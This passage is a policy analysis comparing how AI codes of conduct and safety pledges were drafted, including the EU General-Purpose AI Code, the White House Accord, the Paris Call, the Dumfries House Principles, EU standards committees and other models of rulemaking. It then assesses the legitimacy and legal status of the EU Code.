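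**Companies probably weakened the outside evaluation provision in the second draft but did not control the final result.** The Chairs twice rejected the request to make evaluation optional. Safety groups may have encouraged them, and interface may have suggested the four-week search, but the Chairs' own expertise explains the outcome at least as well. Of the three provisions, this one gives the best reason to think companies would have written a different text.

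## How do other codes and standards divide the work?

The EU asked independent experts to write its Code. Organisers of other codes have given the job to companies, officials, a charity or a standards committee.

| Text | Who started it | Who wrote it | Who else had a say | Who signed or uses it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | US government | US government and companies | Some foreign governments | 15 companies by September 2023 | No dedicated body |
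| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | G7 governments | G7 officials | Companies and others, through a short survey | No signatures, but companies may report to the OECD | No dedicated body |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | UK and South Korea | Governments and companies | No public consultation | 16 companies at first | No dedicated body |
| Microsoft's draft code, September 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Whoever Microsoft chooses | Microsoft | Microsoft |
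| White House Accord, September 2026 | Meta's chief executive | Mainly Meta's chief executive | Nvidia's chief executive and US officials | Six companies | No dedicated body |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | French president | The text names no drafter | About 50 leaders, executives and researchers | Governments and companies | No dedicated body |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles III | Ditchley Foundation | AI companies, officials, academics and charities | Contributors, perhaps without formal signatures | No dedicated body |
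| EU disinformation code, 2018 | European Commission | Platforms and advertisers | A board of media, academic and civil society members | Platforms and advertising bodies | No dedicated body |
| EU disinformation code, 2022 | European Commission | Signatories, with an independent chair | Officials and regulators | 34 companies and non-profits | The Commission, for very large platforms, since July 2025 |
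| EU code on marking AI content, 2026 | European Commission | Independent experts | Companies, civil society and academics | Companies | The Commission and national authorities |
| EU AI standards, in progress | European Commission | A committee of the European standards bodies | National standards bodies | Any company that chooses to | Regulators, under the AI Act |

### Early pledges between governments and companies

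In July 2023 seven US companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to test models before release and to protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined in September. Officials can finish a text quickly if they negotiate only with the companies that will sign it, but each company can insist on promises it already keeps.

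Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on their public conduct. The average company earned about half of the available points, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. A company may guard its weights well without describing how, so the scores partly measure disclosure. But outsiders had only public information to judge by, because the commitments did not require companies to report to anyone.

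The G7 governments wrote their own code through the Hiroshima process in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies had less chance to negotiate the wording, but they did not have to sign it. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published voluntary reports from companies on how they apply the code.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and to state which risks they would consider intolerable. Anyone could check whether a company had published on time. By 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published policies, while the number of signatories had risen to 20. But the governments had let each company choose its own limits, so a company could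 keep the promise with a very permissive framework.

### Texts that companies write themselves

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

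A company working alone can write rules this specific because it knows how it trains its models and needs nobody else's agreement. It can also revise them as soon as they stop working. But Microsoft decides whose comments to take into account, whether its models comply, and whether to keep a rule. This arrangement suits instructions for one company's models, but it is a poor way to settle how much risk a company may impose on other people.

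The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was also largely one company's work, although President Trump published it. (Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The idea came from a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner, according to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the dinner. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped to gather support, and some of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped to shape the text. The process took about a week.

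The result fits on one page and has four parts: internal controls, a team to monitor models, an external auditor, and a board committee to review compliance. It originally had no penalties or dates. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people think should happen next. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a blog post for the free-market Cato Institute, describes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, as Duball reported.

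*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the government's AI task force agreed with the six signatories in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have a monitoring team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

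LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 30 December, give it a narrow task, and meet the deadline. The task force made the accord easier to check by adding dates, but it would also have to specify what auditors examine and who sees their findings.

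### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part, many by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron said the group consisted of heads of state and government, leaders of the largest AI laboratories, researchers and experts. He did not mention civil society, rightsholders or downstream companies.

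The declaration does not name its drafters or specify how long they took. It refers to a United Nations meeting on 23 September, so they finished it within the next seven weeks. It also summarises "today's discussions", and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared at 20:35 on the day of those discussions. Officials had probably written most of it beforehand, which would have left participants little time to change it.

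Published lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but including the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the declaration remains open to new signatures, which may explain part of the difference. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

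The companies' clearest promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because a model can cause harm before its developer sells it. The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that it is keeping to its existing practice.

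The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How demanding this is depends on the country. A provider in the EU already has legal duties under the AI Act, but a company in a country without such standards would have nothing to comply with until its government set or recognised some.

The French safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak, as Stanciuc reported. The text supports that criticism, since it contains no limits on risk that all the companies must observe, no deadlines, and no body that checks on them. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of attempts to strip safeguards from openly released models and the importance of addressing it. But heads of government could hardly have negotiated test methods in one afternoon. They promised a common framework for evaluating models, so the value of the Paris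 Call will depend mostly on whom they ask to write that framework.

### The Dumfries House Principles

According to *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026), King Charles III had invited about 30 AI leaders to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, a few weeks earlier. A royal official said beforehand that the King would listen rather than give his own views. The guests, who included Jensen Huang and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, met on 17 September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then worked on a text in confidential talks with the participants and published ten principles on 4 December.

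The hosts describe the participants differently. The estate's announcement, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), mentions representatives of civil society, the technology sector and government. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to leading voices from the AI sector at the September meeting, and includes academics, civil society and philanthropy among the contributors to the principles. It names six technology companies but no civil society group. Civil society groups may have influenced the wording, but the public can't tell which ones took part or when they joined.

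It is also unclear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories, while Ditchley mentions only people who "contributed to the development" of the principles. An employee who comments on a draft doesn't commit their employer to anything, so Ditchley should say whether the companies signed if it wants people to hold them to the text.

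A royal host can help by bringing rivals together. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI attributed the King's ability to do this to the prestige of Buckingham Palace and Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Because the King was not selling a product and could not fine companies, they might speak more openly to him than to a regulator, but they also had little reason to accept burdensome commitments.

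The principles are very general. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them: AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", people should keep control of it, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. The foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers still had to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage, testing systems and preparing to intervene.

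| Promise | Text | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Seoul commitments | Whether the company published one, and when |
| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | White House Accord, with the December deadlines | Whether the company hired one, but not how good the audit is |
| Have a way to shut down models within the company's control | Paris Call | Whether it works, if the company allows a test |
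| Make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" | Dumfries House Principles | Very little without agreed definitions |

The principles took about eleven times as long as the White House Accord and involved a wider range of people, but they are harder to check. Even with broad participation, a text will be specific only if the organisers ask participants for specific measures and someone resolves the disagreements that follow. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" at the launch. Drafters can often end a disagreement with wording that each side can interpret in its own way, which is harmless in a statement of values but a serious fault in a code.

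Companies seem more willing to sign texts they helped write. Meta signed the accord that Zuckerberg drafted, but not the EU Code or the Paris Call. Governments may behave similarly. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries, not including France, called on 21 September for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration. But authorship can't explain everything, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU Code, the accord and the Paris Call.

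### How two EU codes changed their methods

The EU's code on disinformation is a rare case in which organisers tried two methods on the same subject. Under the first, in 2018, the European Commission set up a working group of online platforms and advertisers to write the code, and a "sounding board" of media organisations, academics, fact-checkers and civil society groups to comment on it. They finished in about four months. The sounding board rejected the code because it lacked clear commitments, measurable objectives and any means of enforcement, but the companies adopted it anyway.

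The Commission asked for a stronger version in 2021. This time non-profits and fact-checking organisations could join as signatories, and Oreste Pollicino, an Italian law professor, led the drafting as an independent "honest broker". The new code appeared in June 2022 with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Its 34 signatories included Google, Meta, TikTok and Reporters Without Borders, which later walked out of the talks on the general-purpose Code.

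Non-profits gained a more lasting role by signing the code. They made commitments suited to their own work and received seats on a permanent task force, where they could question platforms about how they applied the code. The Signatory Taskforce for the general-purpose Code has no comparable seats. Drafters of the general-purpose Code's next version could let evaluators or rightsholders' groups sign their own commitments, such as protecting confidential information, in return for a place in discussions that affect them.

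Wider participation probably helped make the second disinformation code more detailed, but it was not the only change. The Commission had also published guidance on what it wanted, and the EU was about to pass the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Companies therefore expected the code to matter in law.

The new method also did not stop companies from leaving. Twitter withdrew in 2023. In January 2025, months before the code gained a formal role under the DSA, Google told the Commission it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube and would drop those commitments. A company may accept a demanding promise while breaking it has few consequences, then reconsider once a regulator can use the promise against it. Drafters should therefore settle a code's legal effect before they negotiate its measures, or companies may agree to measures they don't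 intend to carry out.

The AI Office kept the general-purpose Code's basic method for its later code on marking AI-generated content, but changed some of the rules on participation. Independent experts again wrote the text, and outsiders again had to apply to comment on it. This time, however, civil society joined providers in the opening workshops. Participants also had about five weeks to comment on the first draft instead of two, although that period again included Christmas.

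Joint workshops may be easier to run on labelling than on safety testing. A company can explain how it marks an image without revealing much that would help an attacker, but a discussion of how a model evades its safeguards may have to stay confidential. The AI Office could still hold joint meetings by default on the next general-purpose Code and close only the confidential parts.

### Standards committees

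In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. Its members come from industry, consultancies, universities, public bodies and civil society, and look for wording that nobody strongly opposes. Experience with product standards makes such committees good at defining exactly what a company must measure and record, which most AI pledges do poorly.

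But companies can afford to send more people. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. Civil society's 9% was about 13 people. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four members each, and Microsoft's representatives regularly led the delegations of Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom. A multinational can also join the national committees that feed into the European one. In France, the UK and the Netherlands, 50% to 58% of the experts on those committees represented corporate interests.

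The campaign group's findings on consultants are more worrying than these percentages. Several people told it that apparently separate experts had supported the same point in meetings, and that others learned only later that they all worked for the same large technology company. In a committee that works by consensus, three experts seem to carry more weight than one, and members can't allow for this unless they know who pays each expert.

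The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that it had refused to make JTC 21's minutes widely available, citing personal data and copyright. The Commission had also called the number of civil society experts exceptionally high for a standards process, though they could still be heavily outnumbered.

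The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which has held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. She asked, among other things, how many members represented each kind of interest, and whether the standards bodies should follow rules on balance, conflicts of interest and transparency like those for the Commission's own expert groups. In November 2026 she called for more openness.

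If the Commission later requests a standard to replace the general-purpose Code, it should first require the committee to publish its drafts and its members' names, as the AI Office did for the Code.

Standards are also slow to write, and the committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. A delay of a year or two may be tolerable for a rule about keeping records, but a test for dangerous abilities can become outdated in a few months. Standards bodies would do better to start with the parts of the Code that change least, such as the format of incident reports, and leave the choice of tests to a text that drafters can revise faster.

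### Three chambers with equal votes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, sets rules for responsible forestry and lets wood producers who follow them use its label. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes however many members it has, so timber companies can't outvote environmental groups by joining in larger numbers. Within each chamber, members from the global North and South have equal weight.

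To see what this would change, suppose 1,000 participants in a body like the Code's Plenary vote on whether companies must publish their safety reports in full.

| Chamber | Members | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and other experts | 700 | 364 | 52% |
| Industry | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Civil society and rightsholders | 100 | 95 | 95% |

If every participant has one vote, the proposal fails with 479 of 1,000 votes. If each chamber has a third of the votes, the proposal passes with 52.3%, the average support across the three chambers. If the rules also require a majority in every chamber, industry can block it alone. So the organisers' choice of voting rule affects the outcome before anyone has discussed safety reports.

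Equal chambers would have guaranteed civil society a share of influence that did not depend on its staff or the Chairs' goodwill. They would also have made the result easier to explain. But someone has to assign organisations to chambers, and each organisation would have reason to choose the one where its vote counts most. A non-profit with technology companies among its members could plausibly apply to two.

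The industry chamber would be a particular problem for AI because far fewer companies develop the most capable models than manage forests. If downstream companies sat in the same chamber, they could outvote the developers on documentation, even though the developers would have to carry out the decision. If developers had a chamber to themselves, perhaps 15 companies would hold a third of all votes.

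The FSC's balanced structure also makes it slow. Its General Assembly normally meets every three years, and the last major revision of its principles took from 2009 to 2012, after which national groups still had to adapt them to local forests. Despite the equal votes, Greenpeace International, an early supporter, let its membership lapse in 2018 because it thought the label no longer protected forests reliably in some regions.

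Forests grow slowly enough for such a schedule, but AI models change within three years. Chamber voting would be more useful for a few lasting questions about AI, such as which categories of harm a code must cover, than for the details of a test. Even then, companies that lost a vote could refuse to sign. The FSC can offer companies that accept its rules a label that some buyers look for, while an AI code needs a law or large customers to give companies a similar reason to sign.

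### Negotiated rulemaking

US agencies can also bring opponents together to negotiate a rule before proposing it. Normally an agency writes the proposed rule itself and then collects comments. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, it can first appoint a committee representing the main affected interests, usually with no more than 25 members. The agency joins the committee and can hire a neutral facilitator. If all members agree on a text, the agency normally publishes it as its proposal, and the public can still comment before the rule becomes final.

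A publisher and a model developer at the same table can question each other for hours and look for a trade, such as stricter dataset checks in return for simpler paperwork, which they can't do in the Code's Plenary.

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese tested whether negotiated rules took less time and led to fewer lawsuits, as supporters expected. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed about 2.8 years on average for a negotiated rule, compared with about three years for rules in general. Opponents challenged six of the agency's twelve negotiated rules (50%) in court, compared with about 26% of its rules overall. Coglianese suggested that negotiation creates new things to argue about, including who deserves a seat, what the committee agreed, and whether the final rule matches the agreement.

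Twelve rules are a small sample, and agencies may have chosen negotiation for subjects that were already likely to end in court. Philip Harter, who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, objected that Coglianese had measured the time unfairly and counted minor lawsuits alongside serious ones. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin later interviewed participants and found that those in negotiated rulemakings were more satisfied and reported learning more. People may value negotiation even if it is no faster, but an organiser in a hurry has little reason to choose it on this evidence.

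The method is more practical for AI than for most industries because AI has so few developers that all the leading ones could have a seat. The small number of seats is a disadvantage for everyone else. Perhaps eight would remain for civil society and rightsholders, whose priorities differ, and someone would have to decide whether a child-protection group or a novelists' association gets the last one.

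Requiring unanimity would also give every member a veto, much as requiring every company's signature would. A government can reduce this danger by reserving the power, as the AI Act did, to write the rules itself if talks fail by a fixed date.

Nearly three years would be far too long for a whole AI code, which the Chairs completed in less than one. A committee could work faster on a single dispute with easily identified opposing interests, and the check on third-party datasets is a good candidate. A dozen people from AI developers, dataset suppliers, publishers and authors' groups could have had six weeks to propose wording, and the Chairs could have written their own if the talks failed.

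## Does a code made this way have a rightful claim to be followed?

A novelist who thinks the Code protects books too weakly, or a company that thinks it demands too much testing, could still have a good reason to accept it. People accept laws they dislike because they helped elect the legislature, because the procedure was fair, or because the law works. Nobody elected the Chairs, so the Code depends more than an ordinary law on a fair procedure and good results.

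### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

In 1999 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and representation, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems effectively. The AI Act has input legitimacy because the elected European Parliament passed it together with national governments. The Code would gain output legitimacy if, for example, an outside evaluator found a dangerous ability in a model before release.

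Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added throughput legitimacy. It depends on how decision-makers work once they have heard people's demands, including how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation they are. The AI Office would have gained some of this legitimacy by sending participants the minutes of the provider workshops early enough for them to reply.

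A non-profit's comments can belong to more than one category. Schmidt acknowledged that such a group may provide input when it passes on its members' concerns, take part in throughput when it works inside the process, or contribute to output if its recommendations become policy. For the Code, it is simplest to treat the choice of participants as input and the organisers' treatment of them as throughput.

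Scharpf thought the EU had to justify its authority mainly by its output, meaning the results it delivers, because Europeans lack the shared identity that helps people accept being outvoted. The Code has difficulty meeting that standard so far, because the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026 and public evidence does not yet show whether the Code has made models safer. For now, the Code's defenders have to rely largely on how the AI Office and the Chairs ran the drafting.

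### More participants or more discussion, more signatures or stricter rules

Organisers often have to trade some of one kind of legitimacy for more of another. If all 300 members of a working group had spoken for two minutes each, one meeting would have taken ten hours. Limiting the speakers to about ten avoided that but left little room for debate. A group of 30 could have held a real discussion, but the AI Office would have had to exclude most of those who wanted to take part.

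Company influence can create a similar conflict. Suppose ten companies pose equal risks, and a strict measure would halve the risk at each company that follows it, but only four would sign. All ten would sign a weaker version that cuts each company's risk by 20%. Either version reduces total risk by 20%, so the drafters lose no risk reduction by accepting the weaker one. But if the law makes the six companies that refused the strict version cut their own risk by even 10%, the strict version reduces total risk by 26% and is the better choice.

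Schmidt argued that such conflicts are not inevitable and that improving one kind of legitimacy can strengthen the others. For instance, publishing the providers' objections without names would have made the process fairer without shutting anyone out, and specialists might have corrected technical mistakes. But in the journal version of her paper, Schmidt (2012) warned that biased or incompetent procedures cast doubt on input and output as well. If companies obtain a weaker measure in a closed meeting, outsiders will distrust it even if it is sensible.

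### Ebers's legal argument

In April 2025 the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the Commission should not approve the third draft without changes. His article, *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), appeared on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law. The argument has four premises:

1. The Code will shape how the Commission enforces the AI Act, so the Court of Justice would treat it as part of EU law.
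2. The drafters must therefore respect the rule of law, both in their procedure and in what they write.
3. No procedural rules governed the drafting.
4. Some of the measures go beyond the Act.

Ebers expected the Commission to approve the Code by implementing act. Since such an act may not amend or supplement a law, he concluded that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving the draft as it stood. He objected that the drafters were changing a law that only the Parliament and the Council may change, not that the measures were unreasonable.

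Ebers relied on the Court of Justice's treatment of harmonised standards but named no case. The leading one is *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked because the rock contained pyrite, which can make the ground swell. The dispute involved a harmonised standard for such rock, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private standards body.

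The Court said it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that met the standard also benefited from a presumption of conformity.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profits asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The Court ruled against the Commission, holding that the public had an overriding interest in reading the standards because people must be able to find out what the law requires.

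### Would a court treat the Code as part of EU law?

In *James Elliott*, the Court said that a standard had legal effects even though manufacturers did not have to follow it and could prove compliance in other ways. That is a response to defenders of the Code who might argue that nobody has to sign it.

A better reply is that the Code lacks the legal effect that the Court relied on. Ebers assumed that an implementing act would give companies that followed the Code a presumption of conformity, as a harmonised standard does. The Commission never adopted one, and the 2026 amendment ruled out both the implementing act and the presumption. MediaLaws notes that the Code also does not bind the Commission when it interprets the Act.

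The argument would have been much stronger if the Commission had given the Code general validity. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, compared that power with a German procedure that lets the state extend a collective wage agreement to a whole sector, including employers who never agreed to it. A company that had refused to sign could then have argued that appointed experts had written binding law for it. The same argument would apply to the common rules the Commission may write if a code fails, since it would also adopt those by implementing act.

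Ebers was right that the Code would influence enforcement. In its October 2026 study of the commitment on risk responsibilities, the European Commission used general principles of EU law, such as proportionality, to interpret the text. This does not make the Code a statute, but the difference may matter little to a company preparing for an inspection.

Courts can also examine texts that do not bind anyone. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled on a French banking federation's challenge to guidelines from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. It found that the guidelines were not binding but still checked whether the agency had stayed within its powers, and decided that it had. Independent experts, rather than an EU agency, wrote the Code, so a court might instead review the Commission's positive assessment of it.

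A company could get a clearer answer by contesting a fine. The AI Act lets the Court of Justice cancel or reduce fines, and the company could argue that the Act never required the measure it had ignored.

### Does the rule of law require a drafting procedure?

The Court's rulings on standards give less support on this point than Ebers needs. In *James Elliott* the Court decided that it could interpret a standard, and in *Public.Resource.Org* it decided that the public was entitled to read one. Neither ruling struck down a standard because the wrong people had written it or because the committee had worked unfairly. Anyone can download the Code for free, so the Commission has already met the demand for access.

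A court might still extend the principle, reasoning that if the public must be able to read a text with legal effects, it must also be able to find out how the text came about. That would be a new step, and the court would have to decide which safeguards the rule of law requires. It could plausibly require published minutes and reasons. It is less likely to require a seat for every affected group, since ordinary EU lawmaking doesn't provide one either.

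### How unregulated was the drafting?

Ebers was largely right that codes of practice lack procedural rules. A 2012 EU regulation on standardisation requires the European standards bodies to encourage the participation of small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups. Codes of practice have no equivalent. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, likewise found that no EU law regulates how the Commission develops such codes, which leaves it wide discretion.

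The AI Office set the admission rules, deadlines and comment format itself and could change them, as it did when it moved the date of the third draft. A participant who thought the Office had treated them unfairly had no drafting procedure to cite in a complaint.

Ebers went too far in writing that the drafting took place without input from the Parliament or oversight from member states. According to the European Commission's timeline, officials briefed the AI Board on 10 December 2024 and the Parliament invited the AI Office and the Chairs the next day, before the second draft appeared. A briefing is weak oversight, but the Board later had to assess the finished text.

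Procedural rules alone would not have guaranteed balanced representation either. The European standards bodies have had such rules for years, yet companies still far outnumber civil society on their AI committee. Torchio and Goodger thought the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully, although it became less transparent towards the end. They recommended official guidelines for future codes, with fairer representation and better coordination.

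### Which measures went beyond the Act?

Ebers gave three main examples of overreach in the third draft. Two of them survived in some form.

| Measure in the third draft | Ebers's objection | In the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk before release | The Act requires evaluation but not by outsiders | Kept, with exceptions |
| Efforts to learn whether a supplier's crawler obeyed robots.txt | The Act contains no such duty | Dropped |
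| Steps against infringing outputs, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms | Neither the Act nor the EU's copyright directive requires them | Kept, with changed wording |

In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, Gil Gasiola (2025) called the rule on outside evaluators controversial. He also listed the safeguards against infringing outputs and the ban on infringing uses, but no check on third-party datasets. Torchio and Goodger therefore seem mistaken in writing that the final copyright measures cover such datasets.

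Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the Code's drafters as saying that it helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Their statement can't settle whether the Code adds to the law, because a measure may add a burden even if its drafters say it doesn't.

A better test is how the AI Office treats companies that haven't signed the Code. Suppose such a company evaluates its model using only its own staff. If the Office reviews that evaluation and accepts good evidence that it satisfies Article 55, the Code has not created a new duty. But if the Office treats the lack of an outside evaluator as a breach in itself, it is enforcing a rule that the Parliament and the Council did not adopt.

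Ebers also assumed that a code's only purpose is to clarify the law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* gives two more purposes, spreading good practice and letting companies voluntarily commit to more than the law requires. On that view, a measure can go beyond the Act without overstepping anyone's powers. But the paper notes that companies would have less reason to accept these extra measures if regulators enforced them like legal duties, and it proposes a "firewall" between the two kinds of commitment. The drafters of the next version could create one by marking each measure that goes beyond the Act.

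The argument gives the AI Office good reasons to adopt a drafting procedure and to avoid treating the Code as the only correct reading of the Act, but it does not show that the Code is unlawful.

### The complaint that consultation was nominal

MediaLaws argued that the organisers had given providers too much access and everyone else too little, whereas Ebers feared that the drafters had asked too much of companies. It said that "involvement" must be meaningful, and that the four large working groups were largely symbolic if their members could not help write the text. It warned that the Code might prove "formally adequate, but politically and socially fragile".

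In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism, because people who are consulted have no assurance that officials will act on what they hear. Partnership, in which citizens and officials share decisions, is two rungs higher.

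The Commission sometimes described the process as if it had reached that higher rung. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP. But the Chairs designed the text and stakeholders commented on it, so a participant who disagreed with the result could fairly object to being called a co-designer.

Consultation can still be meaningful when participants don't share in the drafting. A thousand people can't write a document together, and some comments probably helped bring rights risks partly back into the final text. Consultation is nominal if the drafters would have written the same thing without it, and the Chairs gave so few reasons for their decisions that participants couldn't rule this out. Fuller reasons would have answered much of the complaint without giving anyone else a share in the drafting.

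A court would probably not rule against the Code just because companies influenced it. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on a challenge to the EU's method for measuring cigarette emissions, which relies on international standards that the tobacco industry had helped write. A treaty requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, but the Court held that the industry's participation alone did not make the EU rule invalid. No such treaty covers AI companies, so objections to their access to the Chairs have to rest more on fairness than on law.

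### What the Commission found about affected people

In its opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code takes due account of affected people's needs, as Article 56 asks. MediaLaws summarises its reasons:

- The documentation duties are proportionate to a provider's size and role.
- The copyright measures consider both what providers can manage and how to protect rightsholders.
- The safety measures require providers to consider how their models affect end users, including vulnerable groups.

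All of these reasons concern the wording of the Code. None is evidence from the people affected, such as a summary of what they asked for. Only the reason about safety clearly covers people who neither develop models nor own copyright.

Nobody can tell whether a code's text meets people's needs without first finding out what those needs are. This is true even if, as the Commission can fairly reply, Article 56(4) concerns the content of a code and the text is therefore the right place to look. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image may need the provider to test for this misuse before release, and may also need a way to report the image afterwards. The general instruction to consider vulnerable groups does not guarantee her either of these.

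The Commission could have published each group's main requests beside its finding, so that outsiders could check one against the other.

The Commission may update the Code in response to new technology, emerging risks or experience with enforcement, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. Evidence from affected people that the Code does not protect them should also be grounds for an update.

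### Who is owed a say?

Critics of the drafting disagree partly because they have different views of whom the code governs. Beneš complains in *Input and output legitimacy of the EU revisited* that scholars have concentrated on who governs and for whose benefit, and neglected who is governed. That question is unusually hard to answer for a voluntary code, and each plausible answer leads to a different list of participants.

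| Who is owed a say | Participants in the EU | Participants elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Those whom the code binds | Providers | Foreign companies that offer models in the EU |
| Those whom it affects | Providers, downstream companies, rightsholders, users and people exposed to large-scale harm | Anyone exposed to a risk that crosses borders |
| Citizens, through elected bodies | The European Parliament and national governments | Nobody, except through their own governments' diplomacy |

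The argument for giving people a say in the rules that bind them is that nobody should have to obey an order without being heard. This argument fits criminal law well, but signatories of the Code chose to be bound and may leave. Signing obliges them to follow the Code even if they had little influence on it, much as a person who signs a standard contract has to keep it. Companies that refused to sign have a better argument for being heard, since the AI Office compares their methods with a text they never accepted.

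This principle leaves out the people the AI Act is meant to protect. If only providers had a say, the companies that save money when safety rules are weak would write those rules.

The principle that everyone affected deserves a say solves that problem but gives a say to too many people. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision affects all of them deeply, yet none has a right to vote on it. To deserve a say, a person must therefore also have an interest that others have a duty to respect, such as not being killed by a weapon that an AI model helped to design. A rival company's wish for higher sales is a much weaker ground for a say in the code.

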